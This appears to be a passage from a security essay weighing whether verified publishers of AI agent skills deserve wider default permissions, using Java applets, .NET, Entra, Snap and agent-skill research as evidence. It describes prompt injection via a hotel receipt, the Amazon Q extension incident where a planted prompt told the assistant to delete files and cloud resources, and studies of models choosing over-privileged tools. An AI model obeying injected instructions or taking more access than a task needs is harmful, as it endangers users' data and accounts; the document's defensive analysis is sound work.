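An applet was a small Java program that a browser downloaded with a web page and ran on the visitor's computer. When applets appeared in 1996, they all ran in a sandbox, regardless of who wrote them. According to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025), an applet couldn't reach anything on the machine without the user's permission, and could open network connections only to the server it came from. Java's Security Manager enforced these limits on code from elsewhere but let programs already on the machine do anything.

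Java 1.1 introduced signed applets. According to *Java Security Architecture*, if the computer recognised the signing key as trusted, it treated the applet as local code, which ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Securing Java's *An Introduction to Java 2 Security* calls this a black-and-white trust model because developers could arrange partial trust only with a great deal of extra programming.

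Java 1.2 was meant to treat all code as untrusted at first and let users grant specific permissions to specific programs. But the plug-in that ran applets in browsers didn't offer users specific permissions. *How to Deploy RSA-Signed Applets in Java Plug-in* describes the dialog that appeared after the plug-in verified an applet's signature and certificate. The user could grant access always, grant it for the session, deny it, or view the certificate. Either grant gave the applet `AllPermission`, which removed every restriction. "Grant always" also covered later applets signed with the same certificate, without another dialog. Administrators could replace the dialog by setting up a policy file that listed exact permissions.

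If expense-upload had been a Java applet, Ledger's signature and one click from the user would have given it access to all the user's files. The same click would have given that access to anything else Ledger later signed with that certificate. By 2010 the user didn't have to choose this broader grant. CERT Coordination Center's *Oracle Sun Java fails to properly validate Java applet signatures* (2010) reports that Java's security dialog selected "Always trust content from this publisher" by default.

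The same notice describes a flaw that let attackers change a signed applet without breaking its signature. Sun Microsystems, Java's original developer, learned of it in October 2008, and the fix came out in March 2010. In the meantime, an attacker could exploit users' trust in the applet's signer.

Attackers could also misuse an honest publisher's applet if it had a security flaw. According to the Java coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, an attacker can offer users the flawed applet with its valid signature. Users who have already chosen to trust that publisher see no warning, and the attacker exploits the flaw with all the access the applet has.

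A thief who stole a publisher's signing key could sign new applets as that publisher. In March 2013, a German online dictionary site was serving a malicious applet signed with a key stolen from Clearesult Consulting, a Texas company. The certificate had been revoked the year before, but Java didn't check for revocation by default. Java still treated the applet as trusted, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious Java applet uses stolen certificate to run automatically*.

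In Dark Reading's *Researcher Pokes Holes In Java 7 Security*, Will Dormann, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, says that Java's design confused authentication (who wrote the code) with authorisation (what the code may do), because signing an applet automatically gave it privileges. He advised that users would be safer running only unsigned applets, because those stayed in the sandbox.

Oracle, which had taken over Java from Sun, separated permissions from publisher identity in stages. From April 2013, Java asked the user before running any applet, and Oracle's *Update Release Notes* for that release told developers they could now sign an applet while keeping it in the sandbox. From January 2014, according to Oracle's *Developers* page on the changes, every applet needed a signature from a trusted authority and a `Permissions` entry in its manifest requesting either the sandbox or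 full access. The signature covered this entry. Oracle's *Java RIA security checklist* explains that this prevented an attacker from taking a company's sandboxed applet, republishing it with full access and exploiting a flaw in it.

A skill's permission manifest needs the same protection. If the manifest sits outside the signed files, anyone who redistributes the skill can widen its permissions. But Oracle's version still offered only two levels of access, and the publisher chose which one to request. The user then had to judge the request from a dialog. Krebs on Security (2013) reported in September that researchers had found this dialog easy to subvert.

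Applets disappeared because browsers stopped supporting the plug-ins they needed, not because of these security problems. Oracle noted that by late 2015 many browser makers had dropped the plug-ins that Java, Flash and Silverlight relied on, or had announced when they would. Oracle removed its own browser plug-in in 2018, and OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) removed the remaining applet code from Java 26, released in March 2026. The end of applets is therefore much weaker evidence against the signing rule than the attacks are.

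### The retreat from fine-grained permissions in Java

Java's developers also gave up on the Security Manager, for reasons that weaken the case for detailed permission profiles. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire it, describes a developer who only wants to limit which folder a program can read. The Security Manager had no partial mode, so this developer also had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. The program often had to hold the permissions of any library it used as well. The easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`. OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, which permanently disabled the Security Manager, says that very few applications ever turned it on and that most of those granted their code all permissions.

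Agent hosts can expect some of the same trouble, since AgentBound's machine-written manifests also tended to leave permissions out.

But the Security Manager attempted something harder than AgentBound does. It divided authority among pieces of code inside one running program, using dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks spread through Java's own libraries. AgentBound only has to confine each server as a whole. OpenJDK abandoned the divisions inside the program, but JEP 411 itself recommends containers and similar barriers around the whole program as the better way to keep it from sensitive resources.

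### .NET Code Access Security

Microsoft built a more ambitious system, Code Access Security, into the .NET Framework, its platform for Windows programs. Box's *Security in .NET* explains that it was designed to base permissions on where code came from instead of who was running it. By then, so much code arrived over the internet that even a trustworthy user couldn't tell what was safe to run.

When .NET loaded a program or library, it gathered evidence about the code, such as the website it came from, the publisher's certificate, and a "strong name", which is a name bound to a developer's signing key. Strong names show whether two programs came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is. .NET then used the evidence to place the code in one or more groups, each with a set of permissions that an administrator could change. If the code later tried a privileged operation, .NET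 checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to it.

In theory, this was a clear improvement on signed applets. An administrator could limit programs signed by Ledger to reading one folder and contacting one server. The rule would still apply to everything Ledger signed, including a currency converter that had no use for the folder.

Microsoft made the policy system obsolete in .NET Framework 4. In *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model*, Dai (2009), a program manager on the security team, calls the system "powerful but difficult to use and even more difficult to get right". In a comment published with ITWriting's *The end of Code Access Security in Microsoft .NET*, he added that people had misunderstood the policy and its tools "with severe consequences". He wrote that the team had learned painful lessons and chosen simplicity.

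In the simpler design, the program that creates a sandbox sets the sandbox's permissions. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes in Code Access Security* says that partly trusted code gets the permissions set by the application domain, .NET's term for the compartment it runs in. Developers then write for that one set of permissions, and Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* says they no longer have to check the policy for such programs. The agent host plays the same role as the program that creates the sandbox. It could still take the publisher into account when setting limits, but users wouldn't have to maintain a table matching publishers' names to permissions.

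In *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration*, Microsoft later warned developers not to use Code Access Security to enforce security boundaries based on the origin of code "or other identity aspects". Newer versions of .NET don't support Code Access Security.

Microsoft's warning is partly about the strength of the sandbox, so it is not a verdict on identity-based permissions in general. The same page says that Code Access Security is not a supported boundary around partly trusted code, and that Microsoft won't patch flaws that let code gain privileges by escaping it. With a barrier that weak, any rule for granting permissions would have failed, whether or not it was based on the publisher. Dai's complaint applies more directly to agents. A company with hundreds of skills could easily write publisher rules whose combined effect nobody understands, and nobody would report the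 mistakes that grant too much.

### Microsoft Entra and the verified badge

Microsoft Entra manages the accounts that people use for Microsoft 365 and other cloud services at work. Outside apps can request access to these accounts through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user authorise an app without giving it their password. A consent screen shows the app's name, the permissions it requests and, if the publisher has passed Microsoft's checks, a blue badge.

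Administrators can decide what users may approve on their own. One option lets users consent only to apps from verified publishers, and only for permissions the company has classified as low-impact. A company might classify permission to see a user's name and email address as low-impact, but not permission to read the mailbox. If Ledger were verified, an employee could then sign in to its app with a work account but couldn't approve its access to the mailbox.

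Attackers could get the badge under a false identity. Microsoft (2023) describes how they posed as real companies to enrol in its partner programme, then used the fraudulent partner accounts to add a verified publisher to apps they had created. The security company Proofpoint discovered the campaign on 6 December 2022, and Microsoft says it learned of it on 15 December. Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* says the attackers also imitated well-known brands to persuade people to authorise the apps. According to SecurityWeek, the targets were mainly in Ireland and the United Kingdom.

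The apps requested permission to read email, change mailbox settings, and open files and other data linked to the account, according to Security MEA's *Threat Actors Abuses Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status*. An attacker with that access can read a company's invoices and then write to its customers from a genuine address.

Microsoft said it was tightening the checks in its partner programme and referred the attackers to its Digital Crimes Unit. Redmond Magazine's *Consent Phishing Attack Passed Microsoft Verified Publisher Checks* (2023) points out that Proofpoint had been calling the verified publisher badge inadequate since May 2021. After the attack, Proofpoint advised against trusting an app based on its verified status alone.

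A limit on permissions protects people even when checks fail, though better checks would also help. Where an administrator had chosen the restricted option, a false badge would have let an employee approve only the permissions on the low-impact list. A sensible list would exclude reading mail and changing mailbox settings, so the employee couldn't have granted either. Where users could approve whatever an app requested, the badge made dangerous requests look safer.

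An agent host could copy the restricted option fairly easily. A verified publisher's component might get a few minor permissions more easily, while access to credentials or private files would need a separate decision regardless of the publisher. The hard part is choosing the minor permissions, since some are harmless alone but not when a component combines them with others.

### Classic confinement in the Snap Store

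Snaps are packaged Linux applications that people install from Canonical's Snap Store. Under strict confinement, a snap can use only the parts of the system that its interfaces, the store's term for named permissions, make available. Publishers whose programs can't work within those limits can ask for "classic" confinement, which despite its name leaves the application largely unconfined, much like an ordinary Linux program.

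Snapcraft's *Reviewing classic confinement snaps* describes how the store decides whether a snap may use classic confinement. The publisher makes the request on a public forum and explains why the snap needs it. The security team or a software architect examines the technical reasons, and other staff vet the snap and its publisher. A store reviewer waits until both reviews are complete before issuing the declaration that permits classic confinement.

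A well-known publisher therefore still has to explain why strict confinement won't work. Snapcraft also warns reviewers that a known need for classic confinement "alone may not justify" granting it. In one request, a reviewer wrote that the technical requirements were now understood, then asked a colleague to document the vetting of the publisher.

The vetting can be fairly light. An April entry by cav in *Process for performing Snap Publisher Vetting* (2025) gives the application's name, Freelens, its publisher's GitHub account, the code repository and a link to the request. A post in *Process for reviewing classic confinement snaps* proposes treating members of Snapcrafters, a group that maintains snaps, as already vetted if the snap comes from one of the group's own repositories. The store's staff already decide who joins the group and review its members' changes. This publisher-based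 shortcut covers only the vetting, so the snap would still need a technical reason.

The grant applies to one snap, and the store can revoke it. If Ledger received classic confinement for a developer tool, its expense app would remain strictly confined. Users also have to add `--classic` to the command when they install a classic snap. Canonical's *How to snap* describes this as acknowledging that the snap isn't strictly confined.

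A snap with classic confinement, though, can access nearly everything the user can. A tool that needed to run one compiler outside its sandbox can also read the user's photographs. Canonical's *Demystifying snap confinement* describes classic as a stop-gap for applications that need more than the current interfaces provide. Canonical expects publishers to move back to strict confinement as new interfaces appear. Reviewers record the technical reasons in each request partly to help developers improve the system.

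Agent marketplaces could adopt that habit with little effort. If twenty skills request shell access because they need to convert documents, the host's developers should offer document conversion as a separate permission.

The store's review also works only if people install packages from the store. *How to snap* shows developers how to install a package file they have built themselves, using `--classic` to accept the missing confinement and `--dangerous` to skip the signature check. Developers need a way to do this, but a stranger who persuades someone to install a package with that command avoids both parts of the review.

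### Identity, ceilings and the scope of a grant

| Platform | Was identity alone enough? | Was there a ceiling on what it unlocked? | What did one grant cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed applets before 2013 | Yes, with one click | No | With "always", every applet signed with that certificate |
| .NET Code Access Security policy | Yes, if a rule relied on it | Yes, the permissions in the rule, which could be unlimited | All code that matched the rule |
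| Entra's verified-publisher option | No, the user had to consent and the permissions had to be low-impact | Yes, the low-impact list | One app |
| Snap classic confinement | No, the snap also needed a technical reason | No | One snap |

Signed applets did worst in all three columns, and attackers exploited each weakness. The stolen Clearesult key worked because a signature was enough for Java to trust an applet. Once the applet ran, its permissions had no limit. "Always trust" let attackers avoid having to deceive a user again if that user had already accepted something from the same publisher.

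Entra's restricted option and classic confinement each avoid some of this. Entra can rely on a simple identity check because passing it unlocks so little. Classic confinement grants almost full access, so Canonical needs people to review each request. A marketplace with tens of thousands of skills couldn't review every one the way Canonical does, but it could use Entra's approach for small permissions and keep human review for the rare skill that needs shell access.

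The comparison has limits. Nobody tested these rules side by side, and applets attracted far more attackers than snaps did, partly because browsers ran applets from any page the user visited. The Snap Store's better record on this point may be partly due to its smaller audience.

### Permissions for text

Before a sensitive operation, Java and .NET could check the chain of calls to find every piece of code that had led to it. They could then apply each publisher's permissions to that publisher's code, even when several publishers' code ran in the same program. Agent hosts lack this ability because a language model has no equivalent record of which text prompted a tool call. Wider permissions for Ledger's skill could therefore become wider permissions for any stranger's skill in the same session.

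Text also makes it easier to misuse an honest publisher's component. An attacker had to find a flaw in the code of a company's signed applet to turn it against users. With expense-upload, an instruction hidden in a hotel receipt may be enough, even if Ledger's signature is valid and the skill's code has no errors. If Ledger's reputation determined the skill's permissions, a better reputation would give the attacker more access to use.

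A permission ceiling like Entra's handles this problem better than a signature does, because the service checks what an app may do, whatever the reason for the request. If expense-upload's token permits only draft claims, the accounting service will refuse to delete a claim, whether the request came from Ledger's instructions, a stranger's skill or a line in a receipt.

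## Whether verified publishers should start with elevated permissions

Suppose two expense skills appear in the same marketplace. Ledger, which has proved that it controls ledger.example, publishes one of them, and somebody who has proved nothing publishes the other. Many people would give Ledger's skill more access from the start, perhaps the whole documents folder and an open network connection. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

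1. Verified publishers release hostile components less often than unknown publishers do.
2. Strict defaults cost users time and break features they want.
3. For a verified publisher's components, a wider default saves users more than it adds in expected losses.
4. Verified publishers' components should therefore start with a wider default.

The conclusion depends mainly on the claim that the savings exceed the added losses. A low rate of hostile releases would reduce the losses, and a high cost of strict defaults would increase the savings, but neither alone would ensure that the savings are larger.

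### Whether verified publishers are less often hostile

Verified publishers are probably less likely to be malicious, because attackers who work in bulk use disposable accounts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious payloads in skills, describes attackers republishing the same skill under new author names. In Chrome's extension store, researchers counted 30 developers with more than 100 malware-containing extensions each, according to AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates*. Requiring a domain and a six-month wait for every new account would make these attacks slower and more expensive.

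There seems to be no published study that compares how often agent components from verified and unverified publishers turn out to be harmful. The nearest figure is for Visual Studio Code extensions. *Developers Are Victims Too* (Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues, 2024) analysed 52,880 extensions collected in 2023 and found that 7% of those flagged for harmful content had the verified badge.

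That figure means little without knowing what share of all extensions came from verified publishers. If the share was also 7%, the badge gave users no information. If it was 20%, extensions with the badge were less than a third as likely to be flagged as the others. If it was 4%, they were about 1.8 times as likely. Koi's count put verified publishers at 4% of all publishers, but companies with a badge may well publish more extensions each. Many of the flagged extensions may not have been hostile, since 2,620 of the 2,969 that the researchers counted as potentially harmful used libraries with known vulnerabilities.

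A real comparison exists for websites, and it came out badly for the label. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, starts from the condition a label has to meet to be worth anything. If *s* means that a site has the label and *t* that it is trustworthy, then

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

For a label to indicate trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe, the best-known label of the time, failed this test. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a list of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection: dishonest sites wanted the seal more than honest ones did, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements had positive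 but limited value.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither point shows how the sites behaved after certification. But Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, and SiteAdvisor's tests for spam and unwanted software only partly overlapped with TRUSTe's rules. The study shows that a trust label can be a sign of lower trustworthiness, but it doesn't show that this is true of labels in agent marketplaces.

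Edelman also predicted that such labels get worse over time, because reputable early members build up trust that others can later exploit. Later verified publishers of agent components might therefore not match a good record set by the first ones.

A verified publisher can still have bad intentions. In an experiment that SC Media describes, researchers copied a popular Visual Studio Code theme, called the copy Darcula Official, and added code that sent users' work to the researchers' server. They got the verified badge by registering darculatheme.com. Microsoft has since added the six-month requirement, but some attackers wait much longer. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes a group that ran five browser extensions honestly for years, one of which gained "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, when the extensions had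 more than 300,000 installs, the group sent out an update that let it run any code in users' browsers.

Few attackers have that much patience, so these cases don't refute the claim that verified publishers are less often hostile. They do suggest that a publisher's record is more useful than its verified identity. Among the 15 publishers with the most skills in Liu and colleagues' survey, the share of each publisher's skills flagged for risky patterns ranged from 16.9% to 72.0%. Most publishers have hardly any record, though. The median publisher in Pandey and colleagues' sample had one listing.

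### The Amazon Q takeover

An honest publisher can also release hostile code if an attacker gets into its systems. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its Visual Studio Code extension had more than 964,000 installs by July 2025. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub token with too much access. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

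The code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the apparent attacker told the news site 404 Media the prompt was deliberately defective and meant as a warning. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it did no damage. Amazon published the affected version on 17 July, heard about the problem from security researchers on 23 July, and released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

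No check of the publisher's identity would have caught this, because the release really did come from Amazon. A signature made at the end of the release process would also have been valid. Default-deny would have helped somewhat. No workable profile could have made the prompt harmless, because a coding assistant needs a shell. But a profile that confined commands to a copy of the project and withheld cloud credentials would have left little for the prompt to delete. A wider default based on Amazon's reputation would have exposed users' home folders and cloud accounts for most of a week.

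Supporters of wider defaults could fairly point out that unknown publishers also lose control of their accounts, probably more often, since few have Amazon's security staff. One failed attack can't show how often takeovers happen. But a takeover of a well-known publisher's account reaches more users, because many people install its components and expect no trouble from them, and a wider default increases the harm to each one.

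### Whether the need for access depends on the publisher

Strict defaults can make agents less useful, as when Codex CLI completed fewer tasks with SkillGuard. The effect depends on what a component does and hardly at all on who wrote it. A currency converter from Ledger doesn't need access to the user's files, but a stranger's backup tool is useless without it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) treats trust in a skill as dependent on its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent runs, and notes that a high-risk skill can still be legitimate.

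Three in ten listings that Pandey and colleagues examined showed no sign of elevated capability. If a verified publisher had written them, broader default permissions would not have helped their users and would have given an attacker more permissions to exploit.

NVIDIA applies similar reasoning to skills from its own product teams. Although its reviewers already know who wrote a skill, they still have to ask whether it has more permissions than it needs, and whether its stated use justifies access to the network, the shell, files and environment variables.

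A host can offer every publisher a permission preset for uploaders, which gives those components the access they need without giving the currency converter the same access. This is better than using the publisher's identity as a substitute for function, even if companies mostly publish components that connect to online services.

In one case, a publisher's identity does help show what its skill needs to do. Ledger's proof that it controls ledger.example is also good evidence that Ledger's expense skill has a reason to contact that domain. A host could reasonably allow that connection by default, provided the skill can read only files the user selects for it.

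### A break-even sum

Nobody has measured the savings or the losses from a wider default, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose it saves the user $0.50 per install in prompts and failed tasks. Suppose also that when a release is hostile, each install costs the user $2,000 more than it would have cost under the strict default. For a release with *N* installs and a probability *p* of being hostile, the expected net saving is

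*N* × $0.50 − *p* × *N* × $2,000

This is positive only if *p* is below 0.50 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 4,000. The number of installs appears in both terms, so it doesn't affect the break-even rate. A release with 1,000 installs saves its users $500 and could cost them $2 million, while one with 100,000 installs saves $50,000 and could cost $200 million. Across a marketplace, the 1 in 4,000 limit applies to the share of installs that bring a hostile release, because some releases are much more popular than others.

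The known rates for whole marketplaces are well above that. At the *MalSkills* rate of about 1 malicious skill in 375, the expected added loss would be $5.33 per install, more than ten times the saving. *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle et al., 2025) confirmed 68 malicious extensions among 35,462 in Chrome's store, or about 1 in 520, even though Google had vetted all of them. Both rates are minimums. In the Chrome study, for example, the researchers checked by hand only about a fifth of the extensions their detectors flagged.

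The comparison is rough, because these studies counted components, not releases or installs. Malicious components may be more or less popular than average. The 68 Chrome extensions affected over 13 million users. Still, if the *MalSkills* rate is about right for publishers in general, verified publishers would have to be hostile about one-eleventh as often for the wider default to be worthwhile. Their rate may be that low, but nobody has shown that it is.

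The result depends heavily on which permissions the wider default includes. In the table, where the figures are again invented, the saving stays at $0.50 and only the added loss varies.

| What the wider default adds | Added loss per install if the release is hostile | Highest hostile rate at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the publisher's own domain | $20 | 1 in 40 |
| One private folder, read-only | $200 | 1 in 400 |
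| Documents, a shell and an open network | $2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, with company cloud credentials | $20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

At $20, even an unknown publisher's components would pass the test at the *MalSkills* rate, but at $20,000, verified publishers would have to be about a hundred times safer than average to pass. So the choice of permission matters at least as much as the choice of publisher.

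An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or come all at once. A publisher with a million installs might save its users $500,000 with each release for years, then cost them $2 billion in one afternoon. A single user may accept that risk, but a marketplace that sets the default for everyone has more reason to refuse it.

### Why the risk doesn't stay fixed

The sum uses a fixed rate of hostile releases, but attackers choose their targets partly by what they can gain. Suppose it costs an attacker $20,000 to take over a verified publisher with 100,000 installs. If a hostile release earns ten cents per install under the strict default, it brings in $10,000, which is less than the takeover cost. If wider permissions raise that to a dollar per install, it brings in $100,000. Wider permissions therefore make the publisher's next release more likely to be hostile, even though the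 publisher is as honest as before.

At a given rate of compromise, the total benefit and the total harm to users both grow in proportion to a publisher's installs, so the number of installs doesn't change which is larger. It does matter to an attacker, because breaking into a publisher with a million users may take little more effort than breaking into one with a thousand. A wider default would therefore make the most popular publishers the most attractive targets, though their users would also benefit the most in total. We can't assume that a low rate of compromise, measured while verification grants no extra permissions, will last once it does.

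Labels already help attackers because users trust them. Koi found eleven malicious Chrome extensions, all with a verified badge and a featured place in the store, as Cyber Security News reports in *Weaponized Chrome Extension from Webstore With Verification Badge Infected 1.7 Million Users*.

A marketplace can respond by making labels harder to obtain or steal, for example by requiring hardware security keys or delaying releases. This would probably help somewhat, but honest publishers would also have to spend more money and time.

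### The disadvantage to small publishers

Giving verified publishers wider permissions would most disadvantage the many people who publish very little. Someone who gives away a single skill may not want to buy a domain and keep an account in good standing for six months, as Visual Studio Code requires for its verification tick. Users would see more permission prompts and failures from that person's skill than from an identical one by a verified company, and would probably conclude that the company's skill was better made.

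Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, acknowledges that minimum standards can protect established firms from competition if compliance comes to require a proprietary badge. He considers this avoidable because smaller marketplaces can also check signatures and keep records. His answer works better for small marketplaces than for small publishers. Most attackers can pass any identity check that every hobbyist can pass, and a stricter check excludes some honest people. Both problems are much less serious if publishers gain little by passing.

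### Benefits that don't require wider permissions

Checking publishers' identities is still worthwhile. Bouzoukas imagines that a finance team's agent has forwarded a confidential attachment and the marketplace can't clearly confirm who published the extension responsible or whether it has changed since. He wants marketplaces to verify publishers' signatures so that re-uploading an extension can't hide its source. He also wants them to have a working kill switch and, by default, to give each extension only the permissions it needs to function, with no extra access for publishers who prove their identity.

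A known identity also makes it easier to remove harmful components. Blocking the 30 prolific developers in Chrome's store would remove more than 3,000 malicious extensions, without anyone having to find each one. But a block in one marketplace often doesn't apply in others. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 extensions that stayed in Microsoft Edge's store for an average of 551 days after Chrome's store had removed them as malware.

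Marketplaces can have both of these benefits without changing anyone's permissions. Publishers need some reason to go through verification, and wider permissions would be a strong one, but a marketplace could instead rank verified publishers higher in search results, or require verification from anyone whose component handles credentials.

Fewer prompts are the only benefit that depends on how the host treats the component. If constant prompts lead people to approve everything automatically, as Metere expects, removing needless prompts helps the remaining ones protect users better. Whether a prompt is needless depends mostly on what the action could damage. A prompt is useful before paying a new supplier, even if the skill comes from Ledger, but needless before saving a file to an empty folder, whoever wrote the skill.

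### Three narrower designs

The mildest advantage a host can give verified publishers is to ask the user about some of their actions less often, while keeping the same permission ceiling for everyone. Both expense skills could create draft claims, but the host would ask the user about every claim from the stranger's skill and only once per batch for Ledger's. An attacker who took over Ledger's skill would gain no extra access but would be less likely to be noticed. The host should therefore drop prompts only for actions the user can easily undo, and choose those actions carefully. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt-injection flaws in which the assistants could open a malicious file with commands such as `find`, `grep` or `echo` without asking for confirmation.

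Another option is to add only low-impact permissions, as Microsoft Entra does for apps from verified publishers. For agent components, the best candidate is permission to connect to the publisher's own domain. An attacker who could change Ledger's skill but didn't control Ledger's servers couldn't collect stolen data through that connection. This wouldn't work for Amazon or GitHub, because an attacker can open an account there and receive the data. The host would also have to check the connection in combination with the skill's other permissions.

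The third option starts everyone with the same profile and lets verified publishers request more. The Snap Store works roughly like this, since a publisher who passes vetting still has to give a technical reason for classic confinement. Metere's design also uses identity as a limit, setting a maximum sensitivity for the skills each signer can sign. The host refuses any skill above that level. The number of prompts depends on whether somebody has examined the skill, not on whether the signer is known.

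For shells, private folders and credentials, letting verified publishers request more permissions is the most sensible of the three options. An attacker who steals the verified label can then only request these permissions, so the label is much less worth stealing. Unverified publishers can't request them until they complete the check, but their ordinary components work as well as anyone else's. A host could reasonably add connections to a publisher's own domain. The wider default in the original argument is much harder to justify. It would need a very low rate of hostile releases, but nobody has measured that rate, and the policy itself would tend to raise it.

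### Grants to a publisher, a component or a version

Any of these permissions can cover everything Ledger publishes, all versions of one component, or one exact version. The table shows what happens after a user gives expense-upload access to a private folder.

| The grant covers | Ledger releases a currency converter | Ledger updates expense-upload | An attacker takes over Ledger's account |
|---|---|---|---|
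| The publisher | It can read the folder at once | The update can read the folder | Anything the attacker publishes as Ledger can read the folder |
| The component | It starts with the default profile | The update can read the folder | A hostile update can read the folder |
| The version | It starts with the default profile | The update needs a new grant | A hostile release starts with the default profile |

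Granting elevated permissions to a publisher repeats the mistake of signed Java applets, where "always trust" covered whatever the publisher signed later. Granting them to a component fits what the component does better, but it would not have helped against the Amazon Q or ShadyPanda attacks, which both arrived as updates to software people already used.

Li and colleagues recommend tying trust to a digest of the skill's files at installation. If the files change, the digest no longer matches and the grant lapses. Under this rule, version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q would have started with the default profile. But most users would probably have renewed the grant without much thought, since the release came from Amazon and looked routine. A digest also doesn't cover libraries the component downloads when it runs. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings that declared a dependency, and 99% of them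 had at least one without a fixed version, so their behaviour can change while their own files stay the same.

Asking for permission again at every update would bring back many of the prompts that a wider default was meant to remove. A host can limit these prompts by basing how long each permission lasts on how much harm it could do. Permission to contact ledger.example could reasonably last for the life of the component, while permission to use a shell or read private files should apply to only one version.

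Revoking permissions sometimes has to cover more than the original grant did. If a publisher turns out to be an attacker, the marketplace should block everything it has published, including components nobody has complained about. If the publisher was the victim, as Amazon was, blocking the affected version and replacing the stolen credentials is enough, and a wider block would mostly hurt the publisher's users.

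## Evidence and approvals that can justify an elevated permission

A task can justify extra access better than a publisher's name, but only while the user wants that task done. The expense-upload skill needs to reach the accounting service if the user says "upload my October claims" but not if the user says "add up my October claims", even though the skill, its files and its publisher are the same.

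### Access that one request needs and another doesn't

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories, collects details of the user's computer and sends its report to an outside address. A user who asked for a report with those details, synced to that address, would expect this behaviour. But if the user asked only for a local summary of risky commits, it would be unexpected and might needlessly expose secret keys.

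The researchers call a sensitive action *a* over-privileged for a request *p* if

not Auth(*a*, *p*) or Unnec(*a*, *p*)

Auth means that the request authorizes the action, including the data it uses and where that data goes. Unnec means that the task would still succeed without the action. To pass, an action must be both authorized and necessary. A careful skill that backs up a file before editing it could fail this strict test, because the edit would work without the backup.

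The researchers' tool, SkillScope, checks both conditions. It maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out actions that may not fit the skill's stated purpose. It then writes user requests that should trigger each action, and runs the skill twice per request in an isolated environment, once as written and once without the action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the run without the action still completed the task. If expense-upload still produces the right total with its upload removed, the upload was unnecessary for that request.

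The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of which had over-privileged actions. It found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six others, for an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 94.53%. Among 68,312 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com, SkillScope confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. After checking 300 of these by hand, the researchers estimated that about 94% of the findings were valid. The 9.6% counts skills that took over-privileged actions for at least one request SkillScope generated, so it doesn't measure how often real users encounter these actions.

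The excess came from the instructions in 5,541 of the skills and from code in 1,498, with some overlap, so a host that restricted only scripts would have missed most of it.

Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of fixing the skills. When they removed the over-privileged actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked, because other requests needed the same actions. All 249 worked when they made each action conditional on the request, and the number of over-privileged actions across the test tasks fell from 472 to 54. This is good evidence for tying permissions to tasks. But the conditions are partly sentences in SKILL.md, which the model may not follow, so a host would still need to enforce the limits outside the model.

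### Whether agents can limit themselves

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could work out what each task needs and use nothing more. The test requests were invented and covered email, online shopping and files. Each area had 20 skills and 56 to 62 tools, which the researchers ranked on five levels of privilege without showing the models the ranking. Many requests had both a narrow solution and a broader, easier one.

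In one test, the models read short descriptions of the skills and chose one for each of 600 requests. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7%, depending on the model. In another test, they received a skill's full document, including its limits, and chose tools for 1,543 requests, failing on 45.2% to 66.6%. Most failures were choices that went beyond the minimum, and the rest were empty or unreadable answers.

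The models chose the wrong skill even without an attacker, and the wording of the request strongly affected how often. When a request made the necessary access fairly clear, they failed only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time. When it hinted at a wider scope than the user needed, they failed 75.3% to 87.3% of the time. They also failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests where a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details.

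These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The researchers designed many of the requests to make the broader option tempting, and they didn't tell the models to prefer the least privilege when choosing a skill. The tool test also counted any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even if it was no more powerful. Newer models may do better, although the larger models tested did not consistently outperform the smaller ones.

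*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites another test, with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have worked. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce excess permissions, but the coding agents tested on AuthBench also left out necessary ones, and stricter instructions would probably make that worse. An agent's own request is therefore useful as a first draft, but the host shouldn't treat it as evidence that the access is necessary.

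### Calculating the smallest grant

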